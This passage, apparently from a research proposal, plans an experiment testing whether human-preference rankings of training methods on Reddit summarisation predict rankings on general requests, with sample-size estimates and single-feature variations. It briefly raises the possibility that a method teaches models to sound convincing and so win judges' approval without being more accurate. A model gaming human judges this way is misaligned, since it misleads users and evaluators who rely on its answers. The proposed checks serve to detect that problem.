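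The test would need roughly 2,200 comparisons per method on each task for a 3-point difference in true win rates to be about twice its standard error. Eight methods on two tasks would need about 36,000 comparisons, a little over half the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training. Close agreement between the two rankings, repeated with other pretrained models, would support the proxy claim, while clear reversals that persisted across models and judges would refute it.

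Human preference should not be the only measure. A method that taught models to sound convincing might win on both summaries and general requests, and the two rankings would then agree for the wrong reason. Some of the general requests should have answers that experts can check without a time limit, so researchers can see whether the preferred methods are also more accurate.

Researchers could also change one feature of summarisation at a time. They could raise the length limit from 48 tokens to 500, replace Reddit posts with long reports, give judges less time, or vary the instruction and include some requests that a model should refuse. For example, if raising the length limit changed the ranking of methods but using longer sources did not, short summaries would be a poor guide to long answers but still a reasonable guide to work with long documents.
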